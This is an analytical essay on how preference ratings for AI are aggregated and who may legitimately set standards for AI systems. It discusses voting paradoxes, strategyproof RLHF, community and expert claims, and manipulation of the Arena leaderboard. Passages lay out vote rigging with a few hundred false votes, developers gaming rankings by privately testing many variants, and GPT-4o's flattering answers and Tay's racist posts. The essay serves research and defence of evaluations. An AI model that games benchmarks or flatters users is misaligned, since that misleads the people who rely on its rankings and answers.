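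A group can lack a consistent ranking even when every member has one. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Raters then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference.

A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that an answer drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. In the cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, trains a model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself. This method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the penalty.

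If one answer beats every rival, a maximal lottery always chooses it. In the 60–40 example, it would choose A every time, regardless of the case for B as a compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine a simpler lottery, which picks one rater at random and follows that person's preference. It would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%.

Maximal lotteries can also be very sensitive to the mix of voters. Khalaf and colleagues imagine two groups judging three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. Within each group, every head-to-head contest splits 80 to 20. If 51% of voters are English speakers, the maximal lottery always picks model 1. If 49% are, it picks model 1 and model 3 about half the time each, with a 1% chance of model 2.

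Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximize the win rate in the worst-served group. On Arena's votes, split into four groups by prompt language, the maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite that model's weakness in some languages. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and did better in the worst-served language.

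This result depends on grouping voters by language. Grouping them by age or topic might produce different winners, and a group that the analyst doesn't define gets no protection. A lottery also suits some questions better than others. Few people would mind if a chatbot's tone varied between conversations, but people might object if chance determined whether it told them who won an election.

### More than one acceptable answer

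All these methods start from comparisons, in which a rater who likes both answers must still choose one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysians whether each answer was acceptable. For each of 107 prompts about life in Malaysia, three of them judged three AI-written answers and could accept any number. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers had majority support. A developer who trains a model towards a single winner would discard the other answers that most raters accepted.

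The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah might reasonably prefer the later date. A vote would keep whichever date more raters preferred, while a good answer could give both.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79% figure could reflect either different cultural perspectives or general leniency. The participants' written reasons are better evidence because they show that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical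 points of view.

Majority labels can also make a model overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained a classifier on the majority labels for social media posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The classifier matched the majority on about 80% of the posts where the labellers agreed and 58% of those where they didn't.

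Some drop is unsurprising, since a different trio might have produced a different majority. More worryingly, the classifier's average confidence was still 71% when it mislabeled posts that had divided people between "hateful" and "offensive". Training on the percentages instead of the majority label lowered this to 65% without significantly improving accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that reward models have a similar problem, but they didn't test any.

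### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out a famous limit on voting rules in 1951. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
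- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda rule fails the second condition. In the 60–40 example, removing C reverses the order of A and B even though no rater has changed their view of either. Deciding each pair by majority meets the second condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. A developer who wants one scale for every possible group of raters therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions.

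Arrow's theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally bad or that every disagreement causes trouble. If raters differ only over how long an answer should be, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from the one they prefer, majority votes never form a cycle. The theorem also covers only rules that turn individual rankings into one ranking for everyone, so it leaves other options open. Ratings of how much people like each answer contain more information than rankings do. Lotteries don't produce a ranking, and a model that gives different groups different answers doesn't need a single ranking for everyone. Each of these options has its own difficulties.

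Real reward models can fail even the first condition, which the Borda rule meets. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another, but the reward model scores the preferred answer lower. A reward model calculates its scores from features that many answers share, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. As a result, the settings that best fit the votes overall can reverse a unanimous preference.

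Arrow's theorem concerns people whose rankings conflict, and it has little to do with the flattery in GPT-4o. If every user had preferred the flattering answer, any sensible voting rule would have ranked it first.

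## How organised groups and companies can steer the ratings

Even honest votes can produce a result that most voters didn't want. The risk grows with capture, in which a group or company deliberately steers a shared rating process towards its own aim by voting, recruiting voters or entering models. The 50 AI enthusiasts who dominated one of LAION's datasets pulled its scorer towards their taste, but there is no sign that they meant to. A developer can often reduce this kind of accidental skew by reweighting the votes. Capture is harder to correct because the people behind it can adapt.

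### Where skew ends and capture begins

Suppose 500 anime fans join a picture-voting site and vote for the pictures they like. The result is skewed if they came because they enjoy the site, but an organiser who recruited them to make the next image generator favour anime has captured the site, even though every vote is sincere. This differs from recruiting supporters in an election, where the other side knows about the vote and can campaign too, because most of the generator's future users have never heard of the voting site. The site's operators can't infer the motive from the votes, since both groups of fans would leave identical data. Reweighting would help in either case if the operators know who the fans are.

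Insincere votes can also distort the ratings. In the earlier example, where 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, the compromise B wins with a Borda score of 0.7 to A's 0.6. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer the clumsy answer C to B, B's score falls to 0.595 and A wins. The developer is also misled into believing that about a fifth of the raters prefer C to B, when none of them do.

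The hardest case to judge is a developer that tunes a model to voters' taste. If a company trains a model on Arena's votes, as Arena's own researchers did, and releases it, the model's rank accurately reflects what Arena's voters like. The company hasn't interfered with the ratings, even if the model suits other people less well. It does interfere if it chooses which scores the public sees, or enters a model that differs from the one it releases. A 2025 dispute about Arena was largely about whether companies had done either of these things.

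### How few votes can change a ranking

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of results whose removal would change which model ranked first.

| Ranking | Votes or games | Number removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (Arena's original name), visitors' votes | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena, visitors' votes | 29,845 | 28 |
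| Search Arena, visitors' votes | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench, experts' votes | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 |

In two Chatbot Arena votes, a visitor preferred a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th, to GPT-4-1106-preview. Removing those two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of GPT-4.

This test picks the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never matter. The votes it picks also need not have been cast with ill intent. The basketball result suggests that close races are a large part of the cause, since games aren't decided by votes. Huang and colleagues credit MT-bench's robustness to its expert raters and carefully designed questions, but it also compares only six models, whose scores may have been further apart.

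Models on Arena often have nearly equal scores. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other in a weekly leaderboard report from November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes, a difference no user would notice. Direct comparisons are more informative when the models are closely related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that in votes between versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

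Outsiders may be able to add false votes, though they can't delete real ones. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes and found that a few hundred false votes could raise a model's rank. In a wider test on 22 models, the most effective strategies gained about two places on average, but none of the three models that started in the top five gained more than one.

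A separate simulation, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), estimated that about 700 false votes would move the second-ranked model to first place, and about 3,100 would do the same for the fifth-ranked model. Casting those 700 votes would take about 45,000 attempts, because Arena chooses at random which models a visitor sees. Limits on each user are therefore an effective defence, but the simulation assumed there were none. Arena's developers, who worked with the researchers, already had such limits and bot detection, and were adding logins. In January 2025 they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

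These defences have drawbacks. Requiring a login would deter false votes on the French site compar:IA, but visitors would lose some privacy. Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards votes for unlikely winners. The filter reduced the effect of rigging but didn't eliminate it. Such a filter could also discard the two votes that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' study, even if both voters were sincere.

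### The dispute over private testing

Companies can influence a ranking without casting a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from about two million Arena contests and 243 models. The researchers found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

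Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than proprietary ones. Arena, which had its own reputation to defend, answered them point by point:

| Criticism by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Only some developers seemed to know about private testing, and no academic lab used it | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed |
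| Publishing the best of 20 variants could add about 50 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 | The difference is within the margin of error |
| Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the data, and fully open-source models 8.9% | Open models of all kinds account for 40.9% |
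| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it isn't Arena |
| Arena had quietly retired 205 models but listed only 47 as retired | Arena will mark retired models clearly |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Singh and colleagues counted models with published weights separately from fully open-source ones. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

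The disagreement about points matters more. Testing many variants raises the best score partly through luck. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good variants, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly what you would expect after 3,000 votes. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 11 points too high on average, which matches Arena's estimate. This advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the chosen variant.

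But if voters really prefer some variants to others, a company that publishes only the favourite gets a lasting gain in its rating. Singh and colleagues assumed in their simulation that variants differ considerably, and Arena objected that they had chosen the size of the differences arbitrarily. Their paper is also inconsistent about the result, since a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. In a live test, two promising versions of one Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Their margins of error overlapped, so chance may explain part of the gap. The final scores of Meta's rejected variants would be better evidence, but the researchers had no access to them.

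Arena welcomes the lasting gain because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is convincing only if the model Arena's voters like best is also best for other people. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena is right that ArenaHard is a different test from its leaderboard, though Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between the two. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can make a model more appealing to Arena's voters without making it better overall.

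### Llama 4 Maverick and what followed

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 drew attention to the problem before the paper appeared. Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. Whatever Meta intended, anyone who chose the model for its rank got a version that the voters hadn't rated.

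Arena replied to the paper's criticism of private testing by pointing out that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison objected that a developer can still try dozens of variants and release the highest scorer. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

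Arena announced a narrower change. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the winner's score would be "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after release. This would remove most of the luck involved in picking the top scorer, but it would not reveal how the rejected variants did or stop developers from selecting for what Arena's voters like. Arena also said it would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants.

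Arena has since become a large business whose customers include the companies it ranks. It began selling detailed evaluations to developers in September 2025, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI. Its income gives outsiders more reason to want the full record of private tests, though it isn't evidence that Arena favours anyone.

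Willison also passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to rank models by how much people use them on OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Its customers have a reason to choose well because they use the models for real work. But price also affects their choices, and a single large customer could move the ranking by switching models.

### Fringe groups and deployed models

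The cases of the private variants and the mismatched Llama 4 model occurred on a live leaderboard, but there is much less evidence that fringe groups have changed a deployed model. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay had repeated some of the messages on request, so it is unclear how much it had learned from its users. Either way, Tay is weak evidence about RLHF, because in RLHF raters and a reward model come between a conversation and the next version of a chatbot.

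The GPT-4o update is a more recent sign that users' votes can help change a deployed chatbot, although OpenAI didn't attribute the flattery to an organised group. The studies of false votes all used simulations, but this doesn't show that real attempts are rare. Careful false votes look like ordinary ones, and most companies keep their feedback data private, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing a campaign to influence a chatbot through its thumbs-up button.

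### Removing the reason to lie

Publishing every score would expose selective reporting by companies, but raters who misreport their preferences call for a different remedy. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF methods designed for raters with diverse preferences lack this property.

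One of their examples needs only two raters. Ana cares only about clarity and Ben only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth.

| | Ana's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben are both honest, a method that maximises total satisfaction picks A. But if Ana claims to dislike warmth as much as Ben likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out and only clarity counts. The method then picks B, so Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. Even with more raters, one person who exaggerates can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

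Strategyproofness can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction when there are k raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular person or only ever choose between two particular options. Following one person can leave the other nine with nothing, and the two permitted options may be ones that nobody likes.

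Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof methods as menus. The other raters' reports determine which outcomes are on a person's menu, and the method gives that person their favourite from it, so lying can't help. One such method follows a randomly chosen rater. In the example, it would pick A half the time and B half the time, for an average total of 0.875. That is less than the honest maximum of 1 but more than the 0.75 that results from Ana's lie. Another decides each question by a separate vote. Raters can only choose a side, so exaggerating how much they care has no effect.

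Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature, such as warmth. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. That rater could move the median only by claiming a weight below 3, which would make the answers colder.

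The protection is approximate because each person's weights are estimated from a limited number of comparisons. The method allows for this by choosing the model that does best under cautious estimates. If everyone makes four times as many comparisons, the most a rater can gain by lying falls by half. The method's guarantees also assume that a developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer.

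A minority's strong preferences can also have no effect on the median. If three raters give warmth a weight of 0 and two give it 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0. The method's guarantee of high average satisfaction depends on the mean and median being close when there are many raters, which may not hold if a community is divided.

A public voting site would have trouble using this method because it needs many comparisons from each person, and the median user of 3D Arena cast eight votes. The method also protects against a lone rater who lies, but not against an organiser who controls more than half of the accounts and can set the median to any value.

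## Who has the right to set the standard

Even if a voting site kept out every liar and every organiser with fake accounts, its honest voters would still be setting a standard for people who never voted, and it isn't obvious what entitles them to do that. Legitimacy is the right to set a standard for others, and a person can have it without setting a good one. A town council that chooses an ugly colour for the town hall still had the right to choose, whereas a neighbour who repaints your house while you are on holiday had no such right, even if you like the colour.

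Hume's critics can have the same problem as the neighbour. If their joint verdict reliably picked out the best books, people would have a good reason to take their advice, but the critics wouldn't be entitled to decide what everyone reads. Coyne draws this distinction between correct and legitimate AI outputs. The website New Global Politics makes a similar point about companies that promise "AI for social good", arguing that democracy requires both widely shared benefits and a fair and equal procedure for making decisions of public concern.

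### The argument in four steps

The case against letting a community's taste govern a widely used AI system has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A community may set the standards for its own tools.
2. When a widely used system adopts those standards, they affect outsiders who can't easily avoid them.
3. Whoever sets the standards owes those outsiders a say, or a justification they can accept.
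4. So a community's right over its own tools does not extend to the widely used system.

A developer may still use the community's ratings, which may be very good. But the developer needs a further reason to apply them to everyone, because the members agreed to the standard only for themselves.

Most people would probably agree that a community may set the standard for its own model. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes Dobby, a language model trained to reflect its community's views on freedom and cryptocurrency. The community supplies the training data through campaigns and can use a protocol to check whether someone has changed the model's values. People who dislike cryptocurrency have little reason to object, since nobody makes them use Dobby.

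A standard credited to "the community" may not have been decided by the community as a whole. In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) accept that a forum's discussions can amplify its organisers and most active members while leaving out people who only read, and that many forums never put their rules to a vote. They argue that rules can still gain legitimacy if members can contest them or trust the people who maintain them.

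This answer is fair for a photography club, where a member who loses an argument can leave. It is weaker for an eating-disorder support group, whose members may be ill and have nowhere else to go. The first premise therefore needs the limits that apply to any club, which may set a dress code but must not endanger its members.

### Whether people can simply switch

The obvious objection to the second premise is that nobody has to use a particular chatbot or image generator. Someone who dislikes its style can try another, and a company that annoys enough users will lose them.

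This works only if the alternatives differ. Suppose each of five image generators has a 30% chance of neglecting abstract art. If the developers chose their training data independently, the chance that all five neglect it would be about 0.2%. If they all used the same filter, the chance would be 30%, however many generators there were. Real developers are somewhere in between. Nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave secular answers in English, so a user who wanted a religious answer would have gained little by switching.

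Leaving can also be hard for a user whose old conversations and settings stay behind. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, calls for laws that let people take their data from one service to another. Utah has passed such a law for social media, and Tang reports that legislators in Europe and the US Congress are discussing similar rules that would cover AI. These laws make leaving easier rather than giving users a vote. If they worked well, the second premise would be false for many consumer products, and the argument wouldn't apply to those products.

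They would not help people who never chose the product. Tang expects institutions to use AI models to grade exams, screen welfare applications and summarise public consultations. A person applying for welfare can't ask the office to use a different model, and may not know that it uses one. The second premise is strongest in these cases, and weakest for products like a hobbyist's image generator that has real competitors.

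### What developers may decide for themselves

The third premise seems too broad. A newspaper editor sets the paper's tone without polling its readers, let alone people who hear its stories second-hand. A novelist can change how millions of people think about marriage without owing them a say in the book. Coyne argues that AI developers have similar interests, since they own their models, their reputations depend on what the models write, and they may also have an interest in free speech. Coyne gives these interests considerable weight on style and helpfulness, and a little on everything else.

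Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, objects more broadly to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. One of the paper's five objections is that this call rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer any demand for legitimation. Someone who wants a public vote on a company's chatbot would first have to show that the company is using a kind of power that needs public approval.

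I think this objection succeeds against the idea that merely influencing people gives them a claim.

The third premise has to rest on effects that matter to people and that they can't easily avoid. The welfare applicant meets that test, unlike a reader who finds a chatbot's cheerful prose annoying. The premise also allows a developer to give people its reasons instead of a say, and publishing reasons is far easier than holding a vote.

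Developers' rights don't support the community's claim to set the standard. If a company may choose its model's tone because it owns the model, a forum whose votes set that tone has only the authority the company delegates to it. Coyne compares such arrangements to a government that creates an independent agency and then keeps its distance. The agency has real power, but that power comes from the government, not from the skill of the agency's staff.

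Coyne also sees accountability as a point in the developers' favour, because handing a decision to a panel, even a truly independent one, can make it less clear who is responsible for any harm.

### Who counts as affected

Someone who accepts the third premise still has to say who is affected. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Before a group can vote, somebody must decide who belongs to it, and the group can't settle that by voting. A popular solution is to give a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects.

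The political philosopher Robert Goodin found that this solution is circular in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Which people a decision affects depends on what the group decides, and what the group decides depends on who is in it. Suppose a developer is choosing between two text filters, one of which would remove most writing in Tamil. Tamil speakers lose nothing if the developer picks the other filter, but the developer has to decide whether to consult them before it knows which filter it will pick.

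Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any option might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Because that is impractical, he considered two alternatives, limiting what a group may do to outsiders and making it compensate them for harm.

The first substitute suits AI fairly well. A developer can offer a community's taste as an option rather than the default, so that it mostly reaches people who want it. Publishing a justification also avoids much of the problem, because a developer can give everyone its reasons without first deciding who can vote.

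Some theorists prefer a narrower principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, as residents are subject to a law. It would include the welfare applicant and exclude someone who reads an advertisement that a chatbot wrote. An employee whose boss insists on a particular chatbot would be a borderline case. Despite such cases, some groups are still better candidates than others. Wherever the line is drawn, the 18 volunteers who rated pictures for LAION were not the people affected by Stable Diffusion, or a fair sample of them.

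### What communities can claim

Tang makes the best-known case for letting communities shape AI, arguing that a few researchers and executives cannot know what good behaviour means in every society. Social media companies tried to moderate content worldwide with central rules, and Tang blames this approach for Facebook's failure to stop the Myanmar military's disinformation against the Rohingya.

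Tang's main example comes from Taiwan, where scammers were using advertisements with AI-generated celebrities to defraud people. In 2024 the government sent 200,000 random text messages asking what to do, and 447 people then discussed the problem in groups of ten. They matched the population by age, education, region and occupation. The example is therefore good evidence for consulting a cross-section of the public, but not for giving the decision to people who came together because they share a hobby or an opinion.

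Tang proposes that communities have assistants tuned to their own history, dialect and norms. Tang points out that anyone can hold a local assembly and tune a model to its conclusions, which the first premise already allows. For services that everyone shares, Tang looks to Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers add context to posts. It features notes that opposing camps both upvote, whatever the majority prefers. Under this rule, no one community has the right to set the standard alone, so Tang's proposals fit the four-step argument better than the slogan "from below" suggests.

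Zent and colleagues make a different case, based on what communities are good at. Members know what a judgement will be used for, notice when their needs change, and already have ways of settling disputes.

One invented example is a mental health forum whose moderation tool removes too many posts. Raters who saw the posts out of context might only be able to trade off safety against free expression. The forum's members work out a more precise rule: posts about past struggles get a warning, and posts that encourage current harmful behaviour are removed at once. The researchers can then train a model to tell the two kinds of post apart.

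The example is a good argument for asking members about their own forum, but it doesn't show that the rule would suit a chatbot whose users include teenagers, doctors and novelists. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that fitting many communities' standards into one general model remains difficult, partly because the standards conflict and partly because one community may write a list of principles while another collects examples. They also want communities to be able to refuse to take part, a right that requires authority only over their own affairs.

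Communities could also claim the right to set the standard because they contributed training data. Zent and colleagues note that Wikipedia and Stack Exchange supplied about 6.5% of the data used to pre-train Llama, Meta's language model. People who wrote that material for free may well deserve credit, payment or a say in whether companies use it, but writing it doesn't by itself give them the right to define quality for the model.

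In *The Cultures That Calibrate AI*, Gattupalli makes a stronger claim about how outsiders present a community's own knowledge, using the example of a chatbot asked about land governance. The chatbot might give a tidy summary, or it might begin by explaining who in the community has the authority to speak on the matter. Gattupalli expects typical raters to mark the second answer down as evasive, although for many Indigenous communities, who may interpret a piece of knowledge is part of the knowledge itself.

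Here the community is also the affected party. If a chatbot misdescribes its ceremonies to millions of people, its members bear much of the harm and can't avoid it by switching products. The third premise therefore supports their claim to set the standard, at least on questions about themselves. It doesn't give them a general power to decide what users may learn, since historians, neighbours and dissenting members have interests too.

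### What experts can claim

Experts sometimes claim the right to set a standard because they understand the subject best. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous unsolved problems as a benchmark. Their declaration appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a post by one of the signatories.

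The medallists accepted that AI models can now solve major problems. They argued that a solution matters mainly as a sign of new understanding, which mathematicians then spend years simplifying, teaching and connecting to other ideas. A company that counts solved problems is therefore measuring a proxy for understanding. If it announces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the count may rise without the understanding it used to indicate.

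This is a serious argument about quality, but experts disagree about it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems to gain understanding to those who value understanding as a means of solving problems. Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, worried that the declaration implied that a large share of the profession had the wrong temperament.

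Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, so they can also build on machine-made proofs. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but argues that the companies adopted a bad measure the profession was already using, since universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

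Experts may also find it hard to separate the good of their field from their own standing in it. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry the subject's ideas in their heads, and admits he has a lot of personal status at stake. But he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits that its current practitioners can't foresee.

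Tao regretted that the group behind the medallists' declaration had no time to consult more widely, as the organisers of the earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had done. According to Leiden University (2026), those organisers spent several months bringing different views together. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed their declaration. The medallists' declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, which shows wide support but not what share of mathematicians agree, because people who disagree don't sign.

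If all mathematicians agreed on a standard, they would have every right to use it to decide what their journals publish and what their departments reward. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, explains that one aim of the Leiden Declaration was to preserve this kind of autonomy. But agreement among mathematicians wouldn't give them the right to tell everyone else what a solution is worth, because nobody owns an open problem and an engineer who needs an equation solved has a different use for mathematics.

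The medallists have a better claim as people affected by the companies' choices. Their students train on these problems and their field has to absorb the results, whether or not they use AI themselves. By the third premise, the companies owe them a justification. This is less than control, but more than they would get if the companies treated mathematics purely as a test for their models.

Expert rule has a further drawback even when the experts are right. The philosopher Sean Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, argues that expert rule denies a people the chance to achieve something morally valuable together. A country that abolishes a cruel punishment after a long public argument has achieved something it wouldn't have if a panel of experts had ordered the change. This objection is strong for laws and moral questions but very weak for matters such as the length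 of a chatbot's paragraphs.

### What the public can claim

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel concluded that because people hold different moral beliefs and will continue to, developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair, without first proving which morality is true. He explored three ways to find them: identifying values that different traditions already share (such as human rights), asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and combining people's views through a fair voting method.

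These ideas fit questions of harm better than questions of taste. Human rights may rule out a chatbot that helps to persecute a minority, but they have no bearing on whether it should write long sentences. Asking people to choose without knowing their own position gives more guidance, though they could still disagree. Suppose a brisk style gives 60% of users a satisfaction of 1 and the other 40% only 0.2, while a plainer style gives everyone 0.6. Someone who didn't know which group they would be in might choose the brisk style for its higher average, 0.68, or the plainer style to avoid the risk of getting 0.2.

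Asking the public also doesn't guarantee people a reason to accept the result. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all fail to give people who disagree with a morally controversial output a good reason to accept it. In their view, these methods don't show that the output is right, and they lack the kind of political authority that might oblige people to accept a decision they think is wrong.

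Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum reached a more mixed conclusion in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). Because nobody can be sure which moral view is correct, experts can't fully justify imposing theirs, and a democratic process might provide that justification. But a majority that controls a dominant AI system can also coerce people. They suggested combining expert judgement with public participation, and adding safeguards against any one company monopolising AI.

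Himmelreich's remaining, more practical objections are that public participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative side of government more democratic. This could mean a regulator that answers properly to elected politicians, rather than a new assembly for each AI product.

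If each member of a panel the size of Taiwan's spent two hours on each question, 1,000 questions would take 894,000 hours in total, or about 2,000 hours per member. That is a year of full-time work, and people with young children or two jobs would be the first to drop out. A developer could therefore ask the public about a few general principles, but not about every kind of answer.

The objection about existing institutions is weaker where those institutions do little. No parliament has a rule on how a filter should rate abstract paintings, and few people would want one. For political content or welfare decisions, an accountable regulator might well be better than a panel that a company chose and can ignore. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but accepts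 that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

So far the dispute is largely about proposals. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found clear evidence that major developers had explored democratic methods, but little sign that they had meaningfully adopted them.

### When the same people always lose

A fair public vote still produces losers. Coyne mentions a common argument that they should accept the result because they will have other chances to be in the majority. Suppose 100 questions each split people 60 to 40. If the sides change at random from one question to the next, the average person wins 60 times, and only about one person in a thousand wins fewer than 45 times. If the same 40% are in the minority on every question, they never win, even though each of them has had as many votes as anyone else.

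The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that these persistent minorities do not have equal power even when they have an equal vote, because being numerous is itself a source of power. On this view, arrangements that limit majority rule, such as a federal system that lets a region govern some of its own affairs, can make a democracy more equal.

Reward models make the problem of losing to a majority more frequent. Elections happen every few years, but a user who prefers gentle answers may be overruled in every conversation if most raters prefer brisk ones.

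Not every outvoted group deserves extra votes. People who admire extreme fasting are a persistent minority, but giving their ratings more weight would expose others to advice that could hurt them. A group that is outvoted on one narrow matter of taste has a weaker claim to extra weight than one that is outvoted on many matters, or on something that affects its members' safety or dignity. Somebody also has to decide which groups qualify, and a developer that decides this in private takes back much of the power it gave to communities.

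Another reason extra votes are a poor remedy is that they let a minority help set the standard for everyone else, which conflicts with the four-step argument. A setting that lets people choose gentle answers gives the minority what it wants without taking anything from the majority. Where people must share one result, a minority may need a guaranteed hearing or a veto over a short list of matters that affect it most. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's values and then pushes everyone else to go along. Letting people choose for themselves avoids this more reliably than improving how votes are weighted.

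### Tone, offensive words and politics

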